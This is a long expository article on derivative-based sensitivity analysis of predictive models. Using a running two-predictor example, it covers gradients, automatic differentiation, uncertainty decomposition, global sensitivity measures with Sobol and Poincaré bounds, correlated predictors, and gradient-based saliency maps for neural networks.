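# Derivative-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Predictive Models and the Role of Predictive Uncertainty

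## What does a derivative say about a predictor?

A predictive model is a function that takes known quantities and returns a prediction of an unknown one. For example, it might predict a house's heating bill from its floor area and age. The known quantities are the predictors, which machine learning researchers usually call features, and the unknown one is the outcome. Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's output changes when its inputs change. Its traditional form, described in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), takes the partial derivative of the output with respect to each input. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) give two reasons for doing this with neural networks, which are hard to interpret. The analyst can check whether the fitted function is reasonable,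 and may also learn something about the problem itself. Learning about the problem requires much stronger assumptions than checking the function.

The partial derivative of a function f with respect to x1, written ∂f/∂x1, is the rate at which f changes when x1 moves by a very small amount and every other predictor keeps its value. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives at one point. A small example with two predictors will serve throughout. Its prediction is

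m(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2,

so that ∂m/∂x1 = 2 + x2 and ∂m/∂x2 = x1. At the point (1, 1) the gradient is (3, 1), which means that the prediction rises about three times as fast along x1 as along x2. At (0, 1) the gradient is (3, 0), and at (1, 3) it is (5, 1).

The gradient gives a linear approximation to the model that is accurate only for small steps. Starting from (1, 1), the approximate effect of raising both predictors by 0.1 is to add 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to the prediction, close to the actual increase of 0.41. If both rise by 1, the approximation gives an increase of 4, but the actual increase is 5 because the x1·x2 term is nonlinear.

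The three gradients are local sensitivities because each is computed at a single input point. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) treats this dependence on the chosen point as a deficiency. The usual remedy is to average over inputs, which gives one global sensitivity score per predictor.

### Computing the derivative

The example is simple enough to differentiate by hand. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) lists this as one of four ways to compute derivatives, along with finite differences, symbolic differentiation by a computer algebra system, and automatic differentiation.

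Finite differences require only the ability to run the model. The analyst runs it at a point, runs it again with one predictor raised by a small step h, and divides the change in output by h. The estimate is inaccurate if h is too large or too small. For x² at x = 1, where the true derivative is 2, a step of 0.1 gives 2.1 because the curve bends within the step. A step of 10⁻¹⁶ gives 0 on an ordinary computer because 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ rounds back to 1. Stepping both up and down by h cancels most of the error from the bend but not the rounding error. The method also needs at least one extra run for every predictor. Symbolic differentiation avoids both errors by producing an exact formula, but for a long program the formula can grow exponentially.

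Automatic differentiation breaks the program into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives by the chain rule, using numerical values instead of formulas. In the example at (1, 3), the operations are a = 2·x1 = 2, b = x1·x2 = 3, and m = a + b = 5. Reverse mode works back from the output and computes the whole gradient in one pass. The derivative of m with respect to both a and b is 1. The predictor x1 affects a at rate 2 and b at rate x2 = 3, so the derivative of m with respect to x1 is 2 + 3 = 5. The predictor x2 affects only b, at rate x1 = 1, so the gradient is (5, 1).

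Forward mode applies the same rule from inputs to output and needs a separate pass for each predictor. Baydin and colleagues timed the full gradient of a thermodynamic function of 50 variables. Compared with one evaluation of the function, the gradient took about 29 times as long with finite differences, 8 times with forward mode and 2 times with reverse mode. Reverse mode is faster here but needs more memory, and *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) notes that this memory grows with the number of intermediate values. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, is reverse mode applied to the network's error. The same backward pass can also compute derivatives with respect to the inputs, so a neural network's gradient is quick to compute and exact up to rounding. A random forest, by contrast, averages decision trees whose predictions change in jumps, so its derivative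 is uninformative because it is zero almost everywhere.

### Units and scales

A derivative is measured in units of output per unit of predictor. If x1 is a length and its units change from metres to centimetres, the derivative with respect to x1 shrinks by a factor of 100, even though the model stays the same. Comparing raw derivatives across predictors is therefore meaningless unless the predictors are on comparable scales.

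*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* describes three versions of the local derivative. The raw derivative suits predictors with the same units and similar typical values and variances. The relative version multiplies the derivative by the predictor's value and divides by the output's value to compare percentage changes. At (1, 1), where m = 3, it gives 1 for x1 and one third for x2. This version does not account for how much each predictor varies, and at (0, 1), where m = 0, it would require division by zero. The third version multiplies the derivative by the predictor's standard deviation and divides by the output's. If x1 had a standard deviation of 1 and x2 a standard deviation of 4, the raw gradient (3, 1) would become (3, 4) before dividing by the output's standard deviation, and x2 would rank above x1.

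Derivatives are awkward for predictors that take only the values 0 and 1, because such predictors never undergo a "very small change". The coefficients of a linear regression are its derivatives. To scale them, Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, proposed dividing numeric inputs by twice their standard deviation and leaving binary ones alone. A one-unit change in a scaled numeric input is then a change of two standard deviations. The same is true of a binary predictor that splits the cases evenly, since its standard deviation is one half.

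The right scale depends on the question. In economics, *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) concerns sensitivity to parameters that the analyst fixes in advance. For a single such parameter, the statistic is the derivative times the width of the parameter's plausible range, so it is small when the parameter is known almost exactly, even if the derivative is large. In the running example, x1 and x2 are already on a common scale.

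### The predictive distribution

So far the model has returned one number. Many models return a predictive distribution instead, a probability for each value the outcome might take. Part of its spread comes from the model's own parameters, which the analyst has estimated from limited data. In a Bayesian model a probability distribution over the parameters, the posterior, expresses what the data have left open. Writing θ for the parameters, the predictive distribution averages over them:

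p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ.

One can read this as repeatedly drawing a value of θ from the posterior and then drawing an outcome from the model with that θ.

The running example becomes a model of this kind with two additions:

y = 2·x1 + x1·x2 + θ·x2 + ε.

The noise ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior distribution of the coefficient θ is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For fixed predictors, y is a sum of normal quantities, so its predictive distribution is normal, with mean 2·x1 + x1·x2 and variance 1 + x2².

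The two parts of that variance have different origins. Uncertainty from noise in the outcome is aleatoric, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Uncertainty from limited knowledge of the parameters is epistemic and shrinks as data accumulate. The law of total variance separates them exactly:

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ]).

The outer expectation and variance are taken over θ. For any fixed θ, y has variance 1, so the aleatoric term is 1. The mean of y given θ is 2·x1 + x1·x2 + θ·x2, and its variance over θ is x2², which is the epistemic term. If further data reduced the standard deviation of θ to one half, the total variance at (1, 3) would fall from 10 to 3.25. More data could not reduce it below 1.

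| Point (x1, x2) | Mean | Gradient of the mean | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | (5, 1) | 1 | 9 | 10 |

For larger models the integral has no closed form, so Depeweg and colleagues estimate the two terms by sampling. They draw many sets of network weights and, for each set, many outcomes. The variance of the sets' average outcomes estimates the epistemic part, and the average variance of outcomes within a set estimates the aleatoric part.

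Variance is one of several possible measures of uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives it from a decision problem. If someone must predict a single number and is scored by squared error, the best prediction is the mean, and the expected loss is then the variance. Other losses give other measures, such as entropy. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out that variance suits numerical outcomes but is poorly suited to categories. Variance also summarises a distribution through its second moment alone. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) stresses this limit, since the predictions implied by the parameters can have the same variance whether they form two separate clusters or one broad hump.

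A more basic dispute concerns the split itself. Bickford Smith and colleagues hold that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean several distinct quantities each. They show that in the entropy version of the split, the "aleatoric" term computed from finite data only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and can estimate it poorly. The same caution seems to apply to variances. *Position* (2026) reports that definitions of the epistemic part still vary widely, while there is more agreement on the aleatoric part. The running example avoids the problem only because it assumes that the noise variance is known and the model's form is correct.

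In the row for (0, 1), the derivative of the mean with respect to x2 is zero, so a ranking by gradients would put x2 last. But if x2 moves from 1 to 3 while x1 stays at 0, the variance rises from 2 to 10, and the range that holds 95% of outcomes widens from about ±2.8 to about ±6.2. The ranking does not reflect this change, which a forecaster would want to know about, and this difficulty motivates most of what follows.

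Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences*, simulated ten observations from a linear model in which the outcome did not depend on x2. The estimated slope of x2 was close to zero, but the predictive variance still changed with x2, because ten observations leave the slope uncertain and that uncertainty adds more to the variance at extreme values of x2. If a model's output is a distribution, the analyst has to decide whether to differentiate the mean, the spread, or the whole distribution.

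### Reaction, predictive value and cause

People take a large derivative as support for three claims: that the model's output is sensitive to the predictor, that the predictor helps to predict the outcome, and that the predictor causes the outcome. Only the first follows directly, because it is what the derivative measures, and it is enough for someone auditing a model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts the auditor, who already has facts or norms to check the model against, with the scientist, who trusts the model in order to learn about the world.

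A model's predictions can depend strongly on predictors that are unrelated to the outcome. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a standard tree-based learner on 20 random predictors and an outcome unrelated to any of them. The model's predictions still changed with the predictors, but shuffling a predictor's values in new test data did not make the predictions worse. This can happen even when a model is accurate. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear model with interactions that explained 99.7% of the variance in test data. It contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, although neither predictor was related to the outcome. The two predictors were nearly identical, so their terms cancelled on real cases and keeping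 them did not hurt the fit.

Ewald and colleagues distinguish two senses of "helps to predict." A predictor may carry information about the outcome on its own, or it may add information once the other predictors are known. A variable can meet either condition without the other. A noisy copy of a perfect predictor is informative alone but adds nothing once the perfect predictor is known. A suppressor is a variable with no relation to the outcome that adds information by helping to remove noise from another variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the smallest example, in which x1 is the signal plus a disturbance and x2 is the disturbance alone. The difference x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly, and its slopes in x1 and x2 are equal in size.

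Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example of a suppressor. A disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, yet a model needs age to correct for the normal rise of blood pressure over life. In their two-predictor classification example, the ratio of the suppressor's slope to the informative predictor's slope is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two predictors, and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative predictor and the suppressor. When c is positive, the ratio is negative because the model subtracts the shared noise. With c = 0.8 and s1 twice s2, the ratio is −1.6, so the suppressor's slope is larger in absolute value. Multiplying each slope by its predictor's standard deviation shrinks the ratio in this case but cannot bring it to zero.

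Haufe and colleagues conclude that gradients and many related methods cannot reliably answer the questions people use them for. This is right when the goal is to find variables associated with the outcome. But it is too strong when the goal is to decide which measurements to keep collecting, because dropping the suppressor would make the predictions less accurate.

Even when a predictor's derivative with respect to a feature is zero, the feature can carry information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct an outcome whose mean is X2 and whose spread depends on X1. The best prediction under squared error is x2, which has slope zero in X1, although X1 is informative about the spread. The same happens in the running example at (0, 1).

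A model's derivatives are an even less reliable guide to causation. Molnar and colleagues simulated data from a known causal system and fitted a linear model with five predictors that explained 94% of the variance. All five slopes had a magnitude of about one third, but three of the predictors were not causes of the outcome. A model fitted for accuracy will use an effect of the outcome as readily as a cause. For example, a symptom predicts a disease, but treating the symptom may not affect the disease. A derivative also describes a change in one predictor while every other predictor keeps its value, whereas real changes can affect several predictors at once. In the suppressor example, raising the disturbance in the real world raises x1 and x2 together and leaves x1 − x2 unchanged, although the derivative of x1 − x2 with respect to x2 is −1.

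Even perfect prediction does not determine a model's derivatives. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the models x1, x2 and 2·x1 − x2 make identical predictions, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a general argument from this kind of case. A scientist whose model happens to share the structure of the phenomenon has the same evidence as one whose model predicts equally well through a different structure, so if the first scientist's belief about the phenomenon is true, it is true only by luck.

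Molnar and colleagues allow a causal reading of the curve that shows how the average prediction changes as a single predictor varies, provided that the model performs well and the other predictors form a valid adjustment set. Roughly, this means that holding the other predictors fixed removes the non-causal links between that predictor and the outcome. To judge whether it does, the analyst needs outside knowledge of how the data arose.

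## How are derivatives at many points combined into one ranking?

When the analyst averages the slopes of the running example, 2 + x2 and x1, over a population of inputs, the resulting scores depend on what happens to the signs. With f for the prediction and E for the average over the distribution of the predictors, the three usual scores for a predictor xi are:

AED = |E[∂f/∂xi]|

EAD = E[|∂f/∂xi|]

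DGSM = E[(∂f/∂xi)²]

The absolute expected derivative (AED) is the absolute value of the average slope. The expected absolute derivative (EAD) measures average steepness by taking the absolute value of each slope before averaging. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure (DGSM) is the average squared slope, which gives steep regions more weight. In practice, the analyst averages over the rows of a data set or over random draws of the inputs.

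Suppose x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables. The slope in x1 is then normal with mean 2 and variance 1, and the slope in x2 is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Score for the mean of the running example | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| AED | 2 | 0 |
| EAD | 2.02 | 0.80 |
| DGSM | 5 | 1 |

For x1, EAD barely exceeds AED because the slope is negative only when x2 is below −2, which happens about 2% of the time. For x2, the slope is negative half the time, and AED is zero even though the prediction depends on x2 almost everywhere. An analyst who dropped x2 because its AED is zero would lose the x1·x2 term.

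AED is at most EAD, which is at most the square root of DGSM. The difference between DGSM and the square of AED is the variance of the slope, which is 1 for both predictors here. This variance is zero only when the slope is the same everywhere, as in a linear model without interactions. In that case, AED, EAD and the square root of DGSM are equal.

### When the signed average is the right answer

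Cancellation is a defect in a ranking but is appropriate for some questions. If x2 rose by 0.1 for everyone, half of the predictions would rise, half would fall, and the average prediction would not change. Someone planning a change that affects a whole population may want this net effect, with its sign.

Statisticians call the average derivative the average marginal effect. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) reviews its use. In a logistic regression, which predicts a probability, the coefficients act on a transformed scale and do not give the change in risk directly. Researchers therefore compute the change in predicted risk for each person and average these changes, for example to report the average effect of age on disease risk.

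Analysts often compute a single effect at the average values of all predictors, which takes less computation. Gelman and Pardoe (2007), in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, show that this effect can be far from the average effect across cases. In one of their hypothetical logistic models, most cases lie at the extremes, where the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1. Switching a binary predictor from 0 to 1 changes the probability by 0.03 on average, but by 0.24 at the mean of the other predictor, where there are hardly any cases. In their second model, the effect at the mean is instead too small, at 0.03 compared with an average of 0.11.

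Scholbeck and colleagues also warn that a single signed average can make an influential predictor appear to have no influence. They propose splitting the input space into regions with similar effects and reporting an average for each. In the running example, a split at x1 = 0 gives an average slope in x2 of about +0.80 on one side and −0.80 on the other. The regional averages keep the sign and avoid the cancellation, but there is no longer one number per predictor.

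### Finite steps and discrete predictors

Gelman and Pardoe replace the derivative with a difference between two values of the predictor, which also works for discrete predictors. For a predictor u, with the other predictors v held fixed, their predictive comparison is

(E[y | u2, v] − E[y | u1, v]) / (u2 − u1).

Gelman and Pardoe average the numerator (the change in the prediction) and the denominator (the change in the predictor) separately over pairs of values, then divide. This gives little weight to pairs that lie close together, whose quotients are unstable. For a predictor that is either 0 or 1, the average predictive comparison is the average change in the prediction when the predictor switches from 0 to 1. Unordered categories, such as three colours, have no natural direction of change, so Gelman and Pardoe take the root mean square over all possible switches. They suggest doing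 the same for numeric predictors whose positive and negative comparisons cancel.

Their application is a model of whether 8,446 convicted felons in 39 large US counties went to prison. The coefficient for a conviction for murder, rape or robbery is 2.6 on the log-odds scale, which few readers can interpret. The average predictive comparison is 0.36, so the probability of prison is on average 36 percentage points higher than for a similar person convicted of an offence in the reference category.

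In the running example, finite steps of any size again give average comparisons of 2 and 0, because the mean is linear in each predictor when the other is fixed. For curved functions, derivatives and finite differences can disagree, and Scholbeck and colleagues argue that analysts should abandon derivatives in favour of differences. They give an example in which reading the derivative as the effect of a one-unit change produces an error almost as large as the actual change. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) provides software for computing these differences. The argument is sound when the question is about a definite step, such as one more room in a house, but it is weaker for a general ranking, which then depends on the step chosen for each predictor.

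Engineers also came to use finite steps through a screening method that Max Morris proposed in 1991 for simulators too slow to run many times. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* describes the method. The analyst divides each predictor's range into a few levels, starts from a random point on the grid, and moves one predictor at a time by a fixed step. The change in output divided by the step is an elementary effect. One pass through d predictors takes d + 1 runs, so ten passes with 20 predictors take 210 runs. The mean of a predictor's elementary effects measures its overall influence, and a large standard deviation points to curvature or interactions. Because positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean, later users average the absolute values instead. For predictors spread uniformly over their ranges, that average approaches EAD as the step shrinks.

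The same review criticises the Morris method because its steps are comparable in size to a predictor's whole range and therefore miss finer variation. But large steps help with random forests, whose derivative is uninformative, because a long enough step usually crosses a jump in the predictions.

### From slopes to shares of variance

None of these scores has a natural threshold below which a predictor is negligible. Shares of variance do. The total Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of the output's variance that involves a given predictor, either alone or through interactions. For independent predictors it equals

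Si = E[Var(f | all predictors except xi)] / Var(f).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every predictor except xi is known. In the running example, the remaining variance is (2 + x2)² when x2 is known, which averages 5, and x1² when x1 is known, which averages 1. The total variance is 5, with 4 from the term 2·x1 and 1 from the term x1·x2. The total indices are therefore 1 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both predictors.

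These variances measure how much the predicted mean varies with the inputs. They differ from the predictive variance at a fixed input, which no score in this section uses.

The link to derivatives is the Poincaré inequality, by which a function of one random variable X cannot vary much unless it is steep somewhere:

Var(g(X)) ≤ C · E[g′(X)²].

The smallest C that works for every smooth function g is the Poincaré constant of the distribution of X. For a normal distribution it is the variance, for a uniform distribution it is the squared width of the interval divided by π², and for an exponential distribution with rate λ it is 4/λ². To get from here to the Sobol index, one fixes all predictors except xi, applies the inequality to f as a function of xi alone, and averages both sides over the other predictors. Dividing by the variance of f gives

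Si ≤ Ci · DGSMi / Var(f).

For standard normal predictors C is 1, so the bounds in the running example are 5/5 = 1 and 1/5 = 0.2. Both equal the true indices because the mean is linear in each predictor, and the inequality becomes an equality for linear functions of a normal variable. Unlike the raw derivative, the bound does not depend on units, because changing units scales DGSM and the Poincaré constant by inverse factors.

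*Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) proves that, for normal predictors, the total index is at least the predictor's variance times the square of AED, divided by the variance of f. In the example, this lower bound is 0.8 for x1 and 0 for x2. Together with the upper bound from the average squared derivative, it places the total index between 0.8 and 1 for x1 and between 0 and 0.2 for x2.

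### Why the bound screens but does not rank

A small upper bound shows that a predictor's share of the variance is small, but a large bound doesn't show that the share is large, because the true share may be far below it. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) describes the resulting rule, which treats a predictor as unimportant if its bound is below a threshold such as 5%.

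*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* works through a standard test function of eight uniform predictors, a product of eight V-shaped terms of decreasing strength. The total indices are 0.788, 0.242, 0.034 and 0.011 for the first four predictors and about 0.0001 for each of the last four. The derivative-based upper bounds on these indices are 3.83, 1.18, 0.167 and 0.051 for the first four and 0.0005 for each of the last four. A rule that discards predictors with bounds below 5% correctly removes the last four, but it keeps the third and fourth, whose true indices are also below 5%. The bounds rank the predictors correctly in this case only because they are all too large by the same factor, about 4.9.

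The factor can differ between predictors. For example, in f = x1 + 0.5·sin(4·x2), again with independent standard normal predictors, the sine term never moves the prediction by more than 0.5, but its slope ranges from −2 to 2. DGSM is 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, and EAD is 1 and about 1.27, so both scores rank x2 first. The total Sobol indices are about 0.89 and 0.11, which rank x1 first. The bound for x2 is 1.78, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1.

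The right ranking of x1 and x2 depends on the question. If every measurement of them carries the same tiny error, most of the resulting error in the prediction comes from x2, so DGSM gives the right order. The Sobol index is the right measure of which predictor accounts for the spread of predictions across the population. According to the same review, the two rankings tend to agree only when the model is close to linear.

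A bound is worth accepting in place of the index because it takes less computation to estimate. Estimating the total indices of d predictors directly takes N·(d + 1) model runs, and Yang (2023), in *Derivative Based Global Sensitivity Analysis and Its Entropic Link*, puts N normally in the thousands or tens of thousands. DGSM generally needs fewer sampled points, and reverse-mode differentiation computes all the slopes at a point with at most about six times the computation of one run, however many predictors there are. With 100 predictors and 1,000 points, that is the equivalent of 6,000 runs, compared with 101,000 for the direct estimate. With very small samples, however, the estimated bound may not be a true upper bound. In a test with four predictors, estimates from fewer than 30 points could fall below the true indices.

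### Heavy tails and loose bounds

Some distributions have no finite Poincaré constant. If large values of a predictor are common enough, a function that rises slowly through the tail can have a huge variance, so no constant is large enough for the bound to hold for every function. Converting every predictor to a uniform scale does not help. Roustant and colleagues consider the sum of two independent standard normal predictors. On the original scale, the bound for each predictor is 0.5, exactly its share of the variance. After conversion, the shares are the same, but the function becomes so steep near the ends of the uniform scale that DGSM is infinite.

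Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, instead weight the squared slopes before averaging them:

Si ≤ C(w) · E[w(xi) · (∂f/∂xi)²] / Var(f).

A suitable weight w gives slopes in the tail more influence, which restores a finite constant for many heavy-tailed distributions. It can also tighten a bound that was finite but loose. In the simplest case, which appears in Kucherenko and Song, the predictor is uniform between 0 and 1. The weight x(1 − x)/2 with a constant of 1 then makes the bound exact whenever f is linear in that predictor, while the unweighted bound is about 22% too large. For the V-shaped test function, the same weight reduces the bound only from 4.9 to 4 times the quantity it bounds.

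The difference comes from the shape of the function. Each weight makes the inequality exact for a particular curve, and Heredia and colleagues show that the bound is tight when the predictor's average effect resembles that curve. They therefore estimate the effect from data and construct a weight to match it. This requires an effect that only rises or only falls, which rules out V-shaped effects. In their river flooding model, the weights clearly improved the bounds.

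Poincaré chaos expansions show where the looseness comes from. A chaos expansion writes a random quantity as a sum of uncorrelated terms. Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues (2023), in *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions*, use basis functions whose derivatives are also uncorrelated, and they prove that under mild conditions no other basis has this property. For a normal predictor, the basis consists of the Hermite polynomials, which begin with 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. The running example is already in this form, with coefficient 2 on x1 and coefficient 1 on x1·x2. Squaring the coefficients gives the variances of the two terms, 4 and 1. The numerator of a predictor's Sobol index is the sum of the variances of the terms that involve it.

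A term of degree n in a normal predictor contributes n times as much to DGSM as it does to the variance. The bound is therefore exact when all terms are first-degree, and it loosens as the function becomes more wiggly. For the term 0.5·sin(4·x2) above, DGSM is 2 and the variance is 0.125, so the average degree is 16 and the bound is 16 times too large.

An expansion also gives lower bounds, because squared coefficients are never negative and leaving terms out cannot raise their sum. In two numerical examples, Lüthen and colleagues fitted expansions to a model's derivatives and estimated the Sobol indices with less bias and less variance than the usual polynomial expansion. The method does not cover every distribution. For example, the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, lacks the basis it requires.

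All of these tools inherit the limits of variance as a summary. Yang discusses the ratio y = x1/x2 of two skewed positive predictors, which has a long right tail. The total Sobol indices rate the two predictors as equally important, while measures that use the whole distribution of y put x1 first. Yang's alternative is a bound on entropy, a measure of spread that uses the full distribution. The entropy that remains in y when all predictors except xi are known is, on average, at most

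H(xi) + E[ln |∂f/∂xi|],

where H(xi) is the entropy of the predictor. The second term is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the absolute slope, which for the running example is about 1.68 for x1 and 0.53 for x2. On 1,000 random test functions, this bound gave the same ranking as the entropy measure itself in about three quarters of cases. That is good enough for a first screening, but it leaves many rankings wrong.

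### Correlated predictors

The main objection to all these scores is that they change one predictor while the others stay fixed. When predictors are correlated, such a change can produce combinations that never occur, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Suppose x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.95. Among cases with the same x2, the standard deviation of x1 is only 0.31, so a one-unit step in x1 covers more than three of these standard deviations. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the problem of predicting outside the data with a single predictor. They trained a random forest on data between −5 and 5, where the outcome was x² plus noise, and computed the effect of a one-unit step at each point. Steps that ended beyond 5 gave irregular effects unrelated to the true curve.

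Derivatives are less exposed to this problem than finite steps. If the analyst averages over observed cases, each slope describes the immediate neighbourhood of a real data point. The Morris method lacks this protection because it combines levels of the predictors freely on a grid. But staying close to the data is not enough when the data vary little in the direction of the change. When two predictors are always equal, as in the earlier example, the data do not determine their separate slopes. With a correlation just below 1, the data contain very little information about these slopes, so the type of model and its training largely determine them.

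For finite steps, one remedy is to restrict the comparisons. Gelman and Pardoe weight each pair of cases by 1/(1 + D²), where D is the distance between the two cases in the other predictors. A comparison then counts fully only if the new value of u occurred alongside nearly the same values of the other predictors. Scholbeck and colleagues advise excluding points outside the range of the training data and shortening steps that would leave it. Both methods keep comparisons close to the observed data, but they rely on fewer cases or smaller changes.

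A second difficulty is that DGSM may not change with the correlation between predictors. *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (2018) compares several importance measures at correlations of −1, 0 and 1 between two predictors, and only DGSM stays the same. In the running example, the slope in x1 depends only on x2 and the slope in x2 only on x1, so the DGSM values are 5 and 1 at any correlation ρ. But the variance that remains when only one predictor is unknown is 5(1 − ρ²) for x1 and 1 − ρ² for x2, and the total variance is 5 + ρ². At ρ = 0.9, the remaining variances are about 0.16 and 0.03 of the total, while dividing DGSM by the total variance gives 0.86 and 0.17.

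This insensitivity to correlation is reasonable for auditing the model, since the formula has not changed, but misleading for choosing which measurements to keep, because each predictor can now largely replace the other. The remaining shares can also mislead. At ρ = 0.99 both fall below 2%, so a rule that drops predictors with shares below 5% would discard both and leave nothing to predict from. When predictors are correlated, the analyst has to remove one at a time and recompute the shares after each removal.

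Yang notes that the usual derivation of the DGSM bound assumes independent predictors, whereas the entropy bound does not. Other researchers change what the derivative holds fixed. *On dependency models and dependent generalized sensitivity indices* (2021) belongs to a line of work that writes correlated predictors as functions of independent variables. In the running example, x2 becomes ρ·x1 plus an independent remainder, so a change in x1 also changes x2, and the slope in x1 becomes 2 + x2 + ρ·x1. At ρ = 0.9, the average squared slope is about 7.4 for x1. For x2, with x1 now changing too, it is about 6.7, up from 1. These joint changes in x1 and x2 stay within the pattern of the data. But most of x2's new score comes from x1, so the score measures association and no longer shows what the model does with x2 itself.

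The newest approach scores correlated predictors as a group. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) proves weighted inequalities for several dependent variables at once. These give upper bounds on Sobol indices when predictors are dependent within blocks but the blocks are independent of each other. The results cover several common forms of dependence, including the Gaussian copula, for which the bounds on a flood model were more accurate than those from earlier unweighted inequalities. A block score cannot show how much each predictor in the block contributes, but it avoids the error of discarding two near-copies together, since the pair x1 and x2 has a total index of 1 at every correlation.

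## How do gradient-based explanations of neural networks change the plain derivative?

Averaging sensitivities over many inputs gives each predictor one score. Such a score is not very useful for images, because the same pixel may show a dog in one picture and sky in the next. Researchers who study image classifiers therefore explain one prediction at a time, starting from the derivative at that input.

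A classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of one class score S with respect to every pixel. They displayed the absolute values as an image, called a saliency map:

M(pixel) = |∂S/∂pixel|.

In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Simonyan and colleagues treat the entries of the gradient as such weights near a given image. For colour images, they keep the largest of each pixel's three gradient values.

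Simonyan and colleagues also used saliency maps to locate objects, with a network that had learned only from class labels. The method failed on 46.4% of test images in a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per image. The winner, which had fuller supervision, failed on 29.9%. Saliency maps therefore contain information about where an object is, but they are often speckled and can miss pixels that matter. The later variants are designed to fix these faults.

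### Sensitivity and attribution

A saliency map shows sensitivities, the rates at which the output changes with each input. Many users instead want an attribution, which divides the output among the inputs. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments, x1 and x2, that grow into a total capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an investor should put the next dollar into the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000. The second investment therefore has the higher sensitivity even though the first has the larger attribution.

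The simplest attribution multiplies each derivative by the predictor's value:

Ai = xi · ∂f/∂xi.

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe this "gradient times input" as a linear estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They found that it improved saliency maps considerably. In the investment example, it gives the exact contributions.

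When predictors interact, the shares may no longer add up to the prediction. At (1, 3) the running example has the gradient (5, 1), so the shares are 5 and 3. They sum to 8, but the prediction is 5, because both shares include the term x1·x2, which equals 3 at this point. At (0, 1) both shares are zero, even though the gradient is (3, 0) and the prediction is therefore sensitive to x1.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also has side effects in images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a sharp edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 never appears in the map, so if 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball.

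### Noisy gradients

Smilkov and colleagues attributed the speckle in saliency maps to derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the segment correctly, but the derivatives with respect to a single pixel changed a great deal. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000·x) shows how this can happen. It never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11.

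Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εk), where each εk is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

For the function above, with σ = 0.01, the average approaches 1 as n grows. In the running example, the method does not change the slopes on average, because both are linear and the noise cancels. For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

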